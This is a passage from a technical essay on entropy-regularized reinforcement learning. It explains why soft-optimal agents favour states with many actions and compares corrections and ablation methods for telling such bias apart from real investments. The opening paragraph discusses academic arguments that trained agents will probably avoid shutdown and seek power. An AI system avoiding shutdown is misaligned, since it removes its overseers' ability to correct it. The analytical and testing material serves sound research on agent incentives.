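Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have random goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to model trained agents more realistically by considering only goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that training picks one of these goals at random, and conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, but training may favor some of the consistent goals over others. The theorems better support the more modest conclusion that an agent with no entropy bonus may well move toward a larger set of distinct outcomes.

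### Soft value as a forecast of changing tastes

The entropy bonus can also be defended as a form of option value. Suppose that before each choice the agent sees a random payoff shock αε(a) for every action and takes the action with the highest Q(a) + αε(a). The shocks are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution with a mean of zero,

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x − c)),

where c is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Let M be the payoff of the best action, shock included. M is at most m only if every action's payoff is at most m, so we can multiply the probabilities:

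P(M ≤ m) = exp(−Σ exp(−(m − Q(a))/α − c)).

If V = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α), the sum inside the first exponential equals exp(−(m − V)/α − c), so M has the same distribution as V + αε and its mean is V. The soft value of a state is therefore exactly the expected payoff of the best action when every action receives an independent shock of this kind.

Economists already knew this result. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) use it in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, together with a companion result that the softmax policy gives the probability that each action turns out best. A soft-optimal agent therefore acts just like an agent with no entropy bonus that expects its tastes to change and will act on the new ones.

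On this reading, door B is a sound investment. At α = 0.1, each shock has a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the best of four independent shocks averages 0.139. If an agent in the room really saw these shocks and received them as reward, it would earn 0.139 units per step, and door B would have a plain value of 1.248. The agent would choose the best available action at each step, though its choices would look random to an observer.

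The argument fails for copied actions. If the agent becomes thirsty, every action that provides water becomes more valuable, so two such actions should share a shock. The four actions in the room have the same result, so they should also share one. The best of four identical shocks is that same shock, which averages zero. The room is therefore worth nothing, and the agent should take door A.

Shocks can also be partly shared. In a common extension called nested logit, n equally good actions add λα log n to a state's value, where λ runs from 0 for fully shared shocks to 1 for independent ones. At the default settings, door B is worth more than door A only if λ is above 0.80.

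The same difficulty arises in studies of consumer demand. Fudenberg and Strzalecki point out that with independent shocks, nearly everyone buys something once enough products are on sale, because each product adds another chance of a favorable shock. They also cite a model by Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer in which exact substitutes add no option value.

Keeping options open is easier to defend as foresight when the actions lead to different results and the agent's needs actually change. Even then, the agent has to notice the change before it chooses. If a soft-optimal agent merely randomizes, its value estimates include credit for the shocks, but it doesn't receive them as task reward.

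### The size of the menu and the time of the choice

Fudenberg and Strzalecki proposed a model in which larger menus can also have a cost. In the notation used here, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ [α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α) − κα log n(s′)],

where n(s′) is the number of actions in the next state. The parameter κ measures aversion to choice. With κ = 0 this is the ordinary soft value. With κ = 1, n equally good actions are worth no more than one of them.

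In one of their examples, a student can either start a job now and have no later choice, or go to college and then choose between two jobs. All immediate and later payoffs are equal. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the student goes to college 65% of the time if κ = 0, 50% if κ = 1, and 35% if κ = 2.

κ also determines which items are worth adding to a menu. With κ = 0 the agent welcomes any addition, however bad. With κ = 1 it wants a second item only if it would choose that item more than half the time, and with κ = 2 more than three-quarters of the time. Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they themselves would sometimes prefer a menu with one great item to a menu that adds several awful ones, because choosing takes effort and people make mistakes.

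In another example, a reader can subscribe to a magazine or decide about each issue separately, at the same price per issue. Deciding separately gives the reader flexibility but takes effort. A reader who would skip 10% of issues prefers the subscription once κ is above 0.15. Flexibility is worth more to a reader who would skip 40%, who prefers the subscription only once κ is above 0.74.

The parameter κ affects when an agent prefers to choose. Suppose an agent will receive one of several outcomes at a fixed later date and can choose which one either soon or just before that date. Fudenberg and Strzalecki proved that an agent with κ = 0 prefers to choose early and an agent with κ of at least 1 prefers to choose late. The table applies their results to the two-door example with the default settings.

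| κ | Credit for a second copy of a state's only action | Value of door B | Preferred time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 1.248 | Early |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.624 | Depends on the menu |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Late, or no preference if all outcomes are equally good |
| 2 | −0.069 | −1.248 | Late |

With κ = 0, the agent gets a positive credit each time it chooses, and discounting makes an earlier credit worth more. With κ = 1, the agent is penalized for choosing whenever it favors some outcomes over others, and it is better to delay the penalty.

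The preference for choosing early can lower task reward. Suppose the agent must choose between rewards of 1 and 0, due in 20 steps, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If it chooses at the next step, discounting shrinks the difference between them, so the agent picks the better one only 79% of the time, and the plain value is 0.097. If it waits until the reward is due, it almost always picks correctly, and the plain value is 0.122. But the soft value is 0.142 for choosing early and 0.122 for waiting, so a soft-optimal agent leans toward choosing early and gives up about a fifth of the reward.

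This weakens the comparison with changing tastes, even for actions that lead to different results. Someone who is unsure what they will want should wait to choose until they know. Fudenberg and Strzalecki note that if shocks apply to outcomes, agents never prefer a smaller menu or an earlier choice. In the model that matches soft value, every choice brings a new set of shocks, even one made long before its consequences arrive. The soft-optimal agent therefore prefers to choose early, while an agent concerned about its future tastes would wait.

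Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model leaves out new information, which would give even a soft-optimal agent a reason to wait. Some people, though, like to get a decision over with. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how often people who prefer larger or smaller menus also prefer earlier or later choices.

### Entropy as insurance

Entropy can also protect an agent against errors in its reward function. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, imagine an adversary that sees the agent's policy and then changes the rewards. For a single choice with α = 1, the adversary can replace each reward r(a) with r̃(a) as long as

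log Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε,

where ε is its budget. It does the most damage by setting r̃(a) = r(a) − log π(a) − ε, which takes the most from the actions the agent uses most. The agent's expected reward is then

Σ π(a) r(a) + H − ε.

Since ε is fixed, the policy that maximizes task reward plus entropy has the best worst case. Eysenbach and Levine prove a version of this for whole episodes.

One of their examples has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. The adversary's budget, ε, is log 2, the smallest that allows it to leave both rewards unchanged. An agent that always takes the first action normally earns 2, but the adversary can reduce this to 1.31. A soft-optimal agent takes the first action 73% of the time and earns 1.73 normally and 1.62 at worst. It gives up 0.27 of the normal reward to raise the worst case by 0.31.

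The same reasoning can justify choosing door B. At α = 0.1, an adversary with a budget of log 4 at every step after the doors can take 0.139 units per step from the agent behind door A, because that agent has only one action. Door A is therefore worth 1 − 1.248 = −0.248 in the worst case. In the room behind door B, the adversary can lower the reward of one action only by raising the reward of others, and an agent that chooses evenly among them loses nothing on average. Door B is therefore worth zero in the worst case, which gives it the same 0.248-unit advantage as in the original soft-value calculation.

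This argument also fails when the actions are copies of one another. If reward depends on where an action leads, any change in reward affects all four actions in the room equally. An adversary that can lower the reward for any result by 0.139 units per step can do so behind both doors, and door A is better by 1 unit. Spreading its choices protects the agent only if the reward for one action can fall without the others falling too.

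Learning different routes to a goal can often help an agent when conditions change. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal before the researchers put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained with entropy regularization had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while an agent trained without it almost always hit the obstacle. In another experiment, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Both agents coped with small shifts, but only the agent trained with entropy regularization succeeded at 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and neither coped with larger shifts. In another puck test, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient withstood large disturbances.

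The guarantee is weaker for changes in how the environment behaves. To protect the return from a positive reward r over T steps, Eysenbach and Levine's proof requires training on a different reward,

(1/T) log r(s, a) + H(S′ | s, a).

The second term is the transition entropy, which rewards unpredictable outcomes and is what drew maximum-occupancy agents into the noisy room. Designers need a good model of the environment to calculate it, unless the noise is the same everywhere, in which case they can drop the term. An agent trained with an entropy bonus on the ordinary reward has no such guarantee for that reward.

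An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a kind of converse. For any collection of reward functions, there is a reward whose soft-optimal policy protects best against the whole collection. That reward is log π*(a | s), where π* is that policy, so the designer has to find the policy before writing down the reward.

These results also don't show whether an agent needs credit for future entropy to be robust in practice. In the puck experiment, Eysenbach and Levine compared soft actor-critic with TD3, a standard algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, so the agents differed in both the randomness of their current actions and their credit for future entropy. Yu and colleagues' obstacle test, which separated these two factors, suggests that randomness in the current actions is enough.

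## Removing the credit for having more actions

Setting α to zero ends the agent's preference for door B, but it also removes the randomness from its policy. Some designers want to keep future entropy in the return, either for its robustness guarantee or to produce varied molecules, without rewarding the agent for having more actions. Researchers have proposed several corrections, which differ in what they count as an extra action and so leave the agent with different preferences.

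### Measuring entropy against a uniform policy

The simplest correction subtracts log n from the entropy in every state with n actions. The result is minus the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a uniform one:

H(π) − log n = −KL(π ‖ uniform).

This is zero when the agent chooses evenly, whatever n is, and negative when it favors some actions over others. The same derivation as for the soft Bellman equation now gives

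V(s) = α log [(1/n) Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)].

An average replaces the sum. The agent still uses a softmax policy, so for given action values, its choices are as random as before.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues attribute the effect to the weights in this formula. With ordinary entropy, every available action has a weight of 1, so the sum of the weights is larger in states with more actions. With the KL penalty, the weights are the probabilities of the uniform policy, which always sum to 1. An agent with no task reward then has no preference for states with many actions, which is why their KL agent was indifferent to death.

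In the room behind door B, all four actions are worth γV, and so is their average. The soft Bellman equation becomes V = γV, so the room is worth zero. Door A is worth 1, so the agent takes door B about once in 22,000 trials.

The correction preserves the incentive to make real investments. If the corridor that gives 0.139 units per step is behind door B, the agent still takes that door 92% of the time, because a state with one action incurs no penalty. The correction also leaves option value almost unchanged. In the example with water and fuel, the agent incurs a penalty of α log 2, or 0.069 units, for having to pick the right item from two. That lowers the value of door B from 2.70 to 2.64, still well above the 2.35 at door A.

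The uniform policy must cover only the actions available in the current state. Suppose a programmer uses the same list of four actions in every state and blocks the unavailable ones. Behind door A the agent can use only one of the four actions, so it receives a penalty of α log 4 at every step. Door A is then worth 1 − 1.248 = −0.248 and door B is worth zero, so the agent again takes door B 92% of the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a default policy over a fixed list is equivalent to the original entropy bonus, and find it hard to justify giving the default policy actions that the agent doesn't have.

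### When useless actions count against a state

The KL penalty can also overshoot. Take a state with one action worth 1 unit and nine worth nothing, at α = 0.1. The agent takes the good action 99.96% of the time, and with ordinary entropy the state's soft value is almost exactly 1. With the KL penalty it is 0.77, because nearly always choosing the same action out of ten costs α log 10, or 0.23 units. A state with only the good action is worth 1. (This is the κ = 1 case of Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model.)

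Over a long horizon, the agent may give up reward to have fewer actions. Suppose two doors each lead to a place where one action gives 0.5 units at every step. Door A gives 1 unit immediately, but the place behind it also has three buttons that do nothing. Door B gives nothing immediately, and the place behind it has no buttons. The KL agent values door A at 4.27 and door B at 4.50, so it takes door B 91% of the time, even though door A yields 0.91 units more task reward. Pressing the wrong buttons behind door A would lose the agent only about 0.1 units in total, although an observer might think it chose door B to avoid such slips.

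The agent pays this penalty because the uniform policy gives useless actions as much weight as useful ones. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, let the default policy adapt instead. It becomes p(a), the frequency with which the agent takes action a across all states, and the penalty at each step is

α [log π(a | s) − log p(a)].

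On average this is α times the mutual information between state and action. Their method alternates between setting p to the agent's average policy and setting the new policy in each state in proportion to p(a) exp(Q(s, a)/α). They proved that these steps converge for a fixed estimate of future value, but not that the whole learning process does. Their version for continuous actions was competitive with other methods on simulated robots and did better than soft actor-critic on a four-legged one. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler algorithm, in which the default policy starts uniform and moves slightly toward each action the agent takes.

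Whether this corrects the overshoot depends on the other states. Suppose all ten actions are available in every state. If the same action is best in every state, the default policy converges to it and the value of the state rises from 0.77 to nearly 1. If each action is best in a tenth of the states, and the agent visits them equally often, the default policy stays uniform and the value stays at 0.77. The agent is now penalized for acting differently in different states, so it may give up reward to remain where its usual action works.

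### Dividing the temperature by log n

Mohammadpour and colleagues wanted the entropy bonus to have the same range in every state. With n actions, entropy runs from zero to log n, so they divide the temperature by log n:

V(s) = (α/log n) log Σ exp(Q(s, a) log n/α).

They call the result a decoupled regularizer. If all n actions are worth q, the state is worth q + α for any n of 2 or more. Useless actions no longer lower a state's value, so the state with one good action and nine worthless ones is again worth almost exactly 1. A state with one action has no entropy to adjust, so it gets no bonus.

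In the two-door example, the room earns α = 0.1 at every step, for a soft value of 1. Door B is therefore worth 0.9, compared with 1 for door A. The agent chooses between two doors, so its temperature at that point is 0.1/log 2, or 0.144. The odds in favor of door A are

exp(0.1/0.144) = 2,

and the agent takes door B one time in three, whether the room has two actions or two hundred. It still gives up a third of the available task reward on average because it earns a fixed credit for having any choice at all. With a longer horizon this credit can outweigh the reward at door A. At γ = 0.95, door B is worth 1.9 and the agent takes it 99.8% of the time.

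The problem with a detour through n interchangeable actions has a similar solution. Mohammadpour and colleagues calculated that the decoupled agent takes the direct route with probability 1/3 for any n, while the ordinary soft-optimal agent takes it with probability 1/(n+1). The KL agent takes it half the time, as an agent with no preference would.

Decoupling also limits the harm from loops. With four loops, α = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.139 units per step, the ordinary agent never leaves. The decoupled agent leaves with probability 0.57 at each step, and the KL agent with probability 0.80. Mohammadpour and colleagues proved that in undiscounted, deterministic problems, the decoupled soft value is always finite if the penalty for every step is greater than α. This explains why the decoupled agent stayed fairly close to the shortest path in their grid. Each step there has a penalty of 1 and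 α is 0.4, so wandering never brings a net gain, however many dimensions the grid has.

They also tested the method on the DeepMind control suite, which has continuous actions. With a fixed temperature of 0.25, decoupling did not lower the test reward and in many tasks raised it, although performance still depended on the range of the controls. With automatic adjustment of α, learning failed when the usual entropy target of −1 per control was out of reach. They replaced it with a target that depends on the range. The new target is 77% of the way from the entropy of a nearly deterministic policy, which they define as uniform over a range of 0.001, to the highest possible entropy. For controls between −1 and 1 this gives about −1.06, close to the usual target. For controls between −0.1 and 0.1 it gives −2.8, which the agent can reach.

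Their last experiment used the molecule-building task from Bengio and colleagues, who had left soft Q-learning out of their results partly because it was unstable. States in this task differ in their number of actions, and ordinary soft Q-learning favored states with many. The decoupled version had a higher median reward throughout training than both ordinary soft Q-learning and a generative flow network, the method Bengio and colleagues had introduced. It also found many different high-reward molecules. This is good evidence that the credit for large action sets was harmful in practice. However, the decoupled agent doesn't necessarily produce each molecule in proportion to its reward, because the method does not correct for the number of ways to assemble a molecule.

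Using entropy to judge an agent's uncertainty requires a similar adjustment. *STAPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, compares a decision's entropy with the normal level for the same state. In a kitchen with 32 possible actions, raw entropy was high simply because there were so many actions. In a state with 16 actions, the agent closed an empty cabinet it had already inspected. Raw entropy was fairly low there but well above the usual level for that state.

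### Merging actions that have the same result

Neither the KL penalty nor decoupling checks what the actions do. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the entropy of the action with the entropy of the next state. When actions have certain results, the bonus for taking action a is

−log [π(a) + η(a)],

where η(a) is the total probability of all other actions that lead to the same next state. In the room behind door B, π(a) is ¼ and η(a) is ¾, so the bonus is −log 1 = 0 and the agent takes door A. To find duplicates without a full model of the environment, Baram and colleagues train a network to guess which action the agent took from the states before and after it. If two actions are both plausible guesses, they have the same effect.

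The researchers tested this in four connected rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the top left within 100 steps. They gave it n copies of the action "right". As n grew, soft actor-critic stayed near the start and stopped reaching the goal, while the corrected agent kept reaching it. The KL penalty would not help, because it draws the agent toward a uniform policy, which moves right 92% of the time when there are 35 copies. Decoupling would only lower the temperature by the same factor everywhere.

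On Atari games, Baram and colleagues used a related method that copies each experience to all actions with the same effect. This method outperformed ordinary deep Q-learning, especially when they enlarged the action set to include every sequence of two actions. On simulated robots, the correction to soft actor-critic helped considerably when reward was sparse but made little difference when it was frequent, so standard tasks with frequent reward can hide the problem.

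The correction removes the credit for duplicate actions but keeps it for actions with different results. If each of the four actions in the room led to a different place with four such actions of its own, door B would again be worth 1.248. When results are uncertain, Baram and colleagues also leave out the part of next-state entropy that comes from noise, since a controller gains nothing from it. This leaves the mutual information between the action and the next state, which is the quantity that empowerment maximizes. An agent with this correction may therefore still give up task reward for control over where it goes next.

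### Canceling the number of routes to an outcome

Two routes to the same outcome can differ at every intermediate step, so comparing next states doesn't reveal them as duplicates. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that builds small molecules from fragments. The agent first goes left or right. From the left it can reach outcome X or Y, and from the right Y or Z. If all three outcomes have the same reward, a soft-optimal agent takes each of the four routes equally often, so it ends at Y half the time and at X and Z a quarter of the time each.

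Generative flow networks avoid this bias with a backward policy, written P(s | s′), which gives the probability that the agent came from s if it is now in s′. The designers choose it in advance, and it can be uniform. For each step from s to s′, the correction adds

α log P(s | s′)

to the reward. A route to outcome x then has a probability proportional to R(x) = exp(r(x)/α) times the product of the backward probabilities along it. These products add up to 1 over all routes to x, since tracing back from x must produce one of them. The total for x is therefore proportional to R(x), however many routes there are.

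In the example, X and Z each have one possible predecessor, so their rewards don't change. Y has two, each with a backward probability of ½, so the correction subtracts α log 2 from the reward for the step into Y, or 0.069 units at α = 0.1. Each route to Y is now weighted half as much, so the agent reaches all three outcomes equally often. The correction is zero when every outcome has only one route, as when a program writes a sequence from left to right.

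Tiapkin and colleagues warn that the correction must include the factor α. If a designer added log ½ at α = 0.1, each route to Y would count 1/1,024 as much as before, and the agent would reach Y only about once in 1,000 trials. They say entropy-regularized methods did badly in earlier experiments on this kind of task because of a related mismatch. Those experiments used other entropy coefficients and no intermediate correction. With the correction, a variant of soft Q-learning was competitive with three established ways of training flow networks. On a molecule task with about 10¹⁶ states, it found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of the three.

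The choice of backward policy changes how often the agent takes each route, but not how often it reaches each outcome. If the designers assume that the agent reached Y from the left 90% of the time, the agent still reaches each outcome a third of the time, but it starts by going left 63% of the time instead of 50%. An observer who saw only the first move could mistake this for a preference.

Suppose the agent in the two-door example makes nine choices in the room, without discounting, and then stops. Each step can be reached in four ways, one for each copy of the action, so the correction subtracts α log 4 nine times. This cancels the entropy credit exactly, and the agent takes door B once in 22,000 trials. The room has no loops when each step is treated as a separate state, but *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) proves that flow networks and corrected entropy-regularized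 agents are also equivalent when states can repeat.

The designers still have to recognize which actions and outcomes are the same. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) gives the example of adding a node to a graph of three connected nodes. Attaching it to any of the three gives the same graph, so a program that treats these as separate actions overcounts the step by a factor of three. In *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025), a program connected six nodes into graphs that all had a reward of 1. There are 112 distinct connected graphs, so the total reward should have been 112, but the program estimated it as 26,706, almost exactly the number of graphs when each node has its own label. Rescaling the rewards to correct for duplicates brought the estimate down to 112.

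The KL penalty does not correct for the number of routes to an outcome. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, proved that with this penalty the agent reaches outcome x with a probability proportional to R(x) times the probability that the default policy reaches x. In the example with X, Y and Z, a uniform policy reaches Y half the time, so the KL agent does too. The two corrections also disagree if going left leads to one outcome and going right leads to a choice of nine others, all with equal rewards. The KL agent goes each way half the time, while an agent with the route correction goes right 90% of the time because it gives all ten outcomes equal chances.

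### Which correction answers which question

The table applies each correction at α = 0.1. The middle two columns give a state's value relative to one that has only its best action. In the last column, the outcome is Y from the example above.

| Bonus in the return | Chance of door B | Ten copies of one action | One good action, nine worth 1 unit less | Chance of the outcome with two routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
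| Ordinary entropy | 92% | +0.230 | 0 | 50% |
| KL penalty, uniform default | 0.005% | 0 | −0.230 | 50% |
| Decoupled entropy | 33% | +0.100 | 0 | 50% |
| Next-state entropy | 0.005% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Entropy with route correction | 0.005% | 0 | 0 | 33% |

To find out whether an agent gives up reward just to have more actions available, a tester can retrain it with the KL penalty. If it still takes door B, credit for a larger action set is not the reason. If it switches to door A, the tester should check whether the state behind door B has many useless actions, because the penalty for those could outweigh the benefit of a real investment.

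Decoupled entropy is better for testing whether the size of the action set matters once the agent has some choice. If an agent trained with it still prefers a room with forty actions to one with four, the preference must have another cause, such as task reward. Decoupled entropy is a poor test of whether the agent prefers some choice to none, because it still rewards having a choice.

To tell whether the agent values copies of the same action or actions with different effects, the tester needs next-state entropy. An agent that loses interest in the room under this correction was responding to copies. For an agent that builds something or works toward a final result, the tester can use the route correction to see whether it favors a result for its reward or for the number of ways to reach it.

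## Ablating the entropy coefficient and separating reward from entropy in the value estimate

The corrections above change what the entropy bonus counts, but a tester can also vary only its coefficient, α. If entropy credit causes a reward sacrifice, the sacrifice should disappear as α falls, while a real investment should remain. The table shows the results of varying α in the two-door example, first with the room of four interchangeable actions behind door B and then with the corridor that gives 0.139 units of task reward per step.

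| α | Chance of door B, room | Chance of door B, corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.08 | 49% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 0.05% | 99.3% |
| 0.02 | practically never | over 99.99% |

An observer can't tell the two agents apart at α = 0.1. Halving α makes them almost completely distinguishable, because the corridor's advantage over door A comes from task reward, and a less random agent pursues task reward more reliably.

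A sweep also measures how much each source contributes. For a soft-optimal agent,

α × (log odds of door B) = ΔJ + αΔS,

where ΔJ is the plain value of door B minus that of door A, and ΔS is the same difference in discounted future entropy. The right-hand side is −1 + 12.48α for the room and 0.248 for the corridor at every α. A tester who has measured the first agent only at α = 0.1 and α = 0.08 can draw a straight line through the two results and extend it to α = 0, where it reaches −1, the unit the agent gives up. In larger problems the agent's later behavior also changes with α, so the line bends and the extrapolation is only approximate.

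Some preferences come from both task reward and entropy. If each action in the room gave 0.12 units of task reward, door B would be worth 0.08 units more than door A in task reward alone, and the agent would prefer it at every α. But at α = 0.1 its advantage would be 1.328 units, of which entropy supplies 1.248. A tester who checked only whether the preference survived the ablation would miss that entropy accounts for nearly all of its strength.

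### What can spoil the comparison

The tester has to retrain the agent at each α. Making a trained agent act less randomly is easier, but its learned values still include entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated soft actor-critic by always taking the mean of its policy, which generally gave a higher return than sampling. They warned that the mean action is not generally the one with the highest return, because training also rewarded entropy. At the doors, an agent that always takes its most likely action goes through door B every time and then repeats one action in the room forever. Its value estimate for the room still includes the entropy bonus for the unpredictable actions it took in training.

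Lowering the softmax temperature after training is just as misleading. With values learned at α = 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 0.05, the agent takes door B 99.3% of the time, the same rate as in the corridor column of the table. The tester would see the pattern of an investment whichever of the two was behind the door.

Automatic tuning causes a different problem because the tester no longer controls α. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) introduced the standard method because the right α depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and grows as the policy improves. The method maximizes return subject to a minimum entropy, with α as the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint. The minimum applies to the average over states so that the agent can be precise in some states and random in others.

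That freedom has an odd effect on the choice of door. After the first step, the agent has an entropy of log 4 if it took door B and zero if it took door A. To meet a target of 0.7 over a long run, it must take door B about half the time, and the tuning settles at an α of about 0.08. If door A gave 5 units instead of 1, α would rise to about 0.40 and the agent would still take door B half the time. An observer who kept raising the reward at door A would find no amount that made the agent give up the room, and might conclude that the room held something extremely valuable.

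The tester should therefore record α throughout training or fix it, because even a decaying α may not reach zero. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline, lets soft actor-critic tune α but never below 0.018. It also lowers γ from the usual 0.99 to 0.95, to shorten the planning horizon relative to a bonus for completing the route. This cuts the weight on a steady stream of either entropy or task reward to a fifth, so changing γ cannot replace changing α.

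α affects the soft-optimal policy only through its ratio to the rewards. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore left α out of most of their formulas and tuned the scale of the rewards instead. In their tests on a simulated four-legged robot, small rewards produced a nearly uniform policy that failed to exploit them. With large rewards, the agent learned quickly at first, but its policy became almost deterministic and got stuck. If the tester halves α and the training program also halves the rewards at the doors, the agent's behavior doesn't change. Many training programs rescale rewards automatically, so the tester has to check the rewards that reach the learning algorithm.

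The same α can also add different amounts of entropy bonus in different programs. Some algorithms add up several steps of actual experience before relying on the value estimate. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kozuno and colleagues found in 2021 that the entropy terms for the intermediate steps made learning unstable, and kept only the last one. If a program did this with five-step targets, the agent would receive the bonus only once every five steps. Door B would be worth 0.20 instead of 1.248, and the agent would take it about once in 3,000 trials with α still at 0.1. Kleuker and colleagues kept all the entropy terms and found that multi-step targets worked well with stored experience, most clearly in continuous control.

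### When a low α hides a real investment

An agent with little randomness may never find out what is behind door B. An agent that has learned that door A gives 1 unit, but still estimates door B at zero, tries door B about once in 22,000 trials at α = 0.1 and about once in 485 million at α = 0.05. If the corridor is behind door B, the agent at α = 0.05 will keep taking door A, and a tester will wrongly conclude that the preference for door B at α = 0.1 came from entropy.

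Zhang and colleagues observed something close to this in a task called Obstacle2D. The agent starts 3 units from a goal that is behind a wall. It is rewarded for getting closer, receives 500 for reaching the goal, and loses 200 for hitting the wall. A first move to the end of the wall brings it about 0.8 units closer, while a move straight toward the wall can bring it 2 units closer, so going around is an investment of roughly 1 unit. Soft actor-critic with α = 0.2 went around. PPO with an entropy coefficient of zero stayed in front of the wall, and its policy narrowed until it stopped trying alternatives. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, but anyone who treated this comparison as an ablation of the entropy coefficient would have mistaken a good investment for entropy-seeking.

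The best-known remedy is annealing: training at a moderate α until the policy settles, then lowering α in small steps. The agent with the corridor has already learned the corridor's value when α begins to fall, so it keeps taking door B. The agent with the room switches to door A once α falls below 0.080. The starting α also matters, because an agent that begins at α = 1 takes door A only about once in 96,000 trials and may have no useful estimate of door A once α is low.

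Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, analyzed how fast α should fall. They split the agent's error into the part that more training would remove and the bias that the entropy term causes. With a fixed α, the first part shrinks exponentially but the bias stays, so longer training at α = 0.1 would only bring the agent closer to taking door B exactly 92% of the time. With a finite set of actions, the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/s if α falls as 1/(s + 1), where s is the training time. For continuous actions, they proved a rate of about 1/√s under further conditions, with α falling as 1/√(s + 1). These results assume that the algorithm knows the exact gradient, so they show how to remove the bias but not how to find a corridor the agent has never entered.

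Annealing can also preserve a habit, as when the two-legged robot kept doing the splits after its entropy bonus had shrunk almost to zero. To check for this, a tester can also train a fresh agent at the low α and compare the two agents' task reward. If the annealed agent takes door B and earns more than the fresh one, it has kept an investment that the fresh agent failed to find. If it earns less, entropy or habit better explains its choice.

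For small problems with known rules, the tester can avoid exploration by solving the soft Bellman equation directly at several values of α, and the ordinary Bellman equation at α = 0. Reducing the error about tenfold takes at most 22 rounds of calculation at γ = 0.9 and 229 at γ = 0.99. The tester can also check the trained agent against these solutions. If its choices match neither the solution at its own α nor the one at zero, incomplete training or faulty estimates probably contributed.

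Another remedy, used in SACLite, is to keep the agent's actions random but remove entropy from its value estimates. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026), which trains agents from camera images, tried entropy in both the actor and the critic. It found that using entropy only in the actor, with the same amount of exploration in every state, generally did well across tasks and was easier to tune. This suggests that a tester can often drop future entropy from the value estimates without losing much performance.

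Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a less drastic version, in which the agent computes values at one temperature and acts at a higher one. With values computed at 0.01 and actions chosen at 0.1, the room behind door B is worth only 0.125, and the agent enters it about once in 6,300 trials. It still takes door B 92% of the time when the corridor is there. Because the values are computed as if the agent will act less randomly than it does, they would not reflect the danger of the ledge, as with Q-learning.

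Their method also removes a preference that ordinary annealing leaves in place. If door A gives nothing, the soft-optimal agent still prefers the room behind door B by 262,144 to 1, however small α becomes. With values computed at a temperature of 0.001 and actions chosen at 0.1, it takes door B 53% of the time. Jhaveri and colleagues used a penalty for departing from a reference policy instead of an entropy bonus. They proved that if both temperatures go to zero, and the ratio of the value temperature to the action temperature does too, the agent's policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the best actions. The proof assumes a condition that holds for a finite set of actions if the reference gives each of them some minimum probability. With a uniform reference, the agent ends up choosing evenly among the best actions.

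With continuous actions, the soft value may not approach the best possible return as the temperature falls. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 only for exactly ½. A random choice over the range has zero probability of hitting that number, so the soft value approaches 0 instead of 1. Gradual annealing therefore can't find a reward that depends on one exact action, unless nearby actions also earn something.

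### Separate critics for reward and entropy

Retraining at many values of α takes time, and each retrained agent may behave differently. A tester can learn more from a single agent by splitting its value estimate. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, train one critic for task reward and another for entropy:

Q_r = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Q_e = E[γH₁ + γ²H₂ + …].

The soft value of an action, which leaves out the entropy of the current choice, is Q_r + αQ_e. The two critics immediately separate cases that look identical from outside:

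| Choice | Q_r | Q_e | Soft value at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Door B, with the room | 0 | 12.48 | 1.248 |
| Door B, with the corridor | 1.248 | 0 | 1.248 |

The design keeps α out of both critics' targets so that automatic tuning no longer changes the values the critics have to learn. Separate critics explain the agent's preference for door B, but the agent still takes that door 92% of the time because the policy still maximizes the same combination of reward and entropy.

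The entropy critic also gives a tighter ceiling on lost task reward. The general ceiling of 1.386 units assumes the highest possible entropy at every step. The agent's expected entropy from the moment of its choice is 11.78, and multiplying this by α gives a ceiling of 1.18 units. The agent loses 0.92 units. The gap between the two ceilings could be much greater in a large problem where the agent acts predictably most of the time, and a tester could then rule out entropy as the explanation for losses that the general ceiling would allow.

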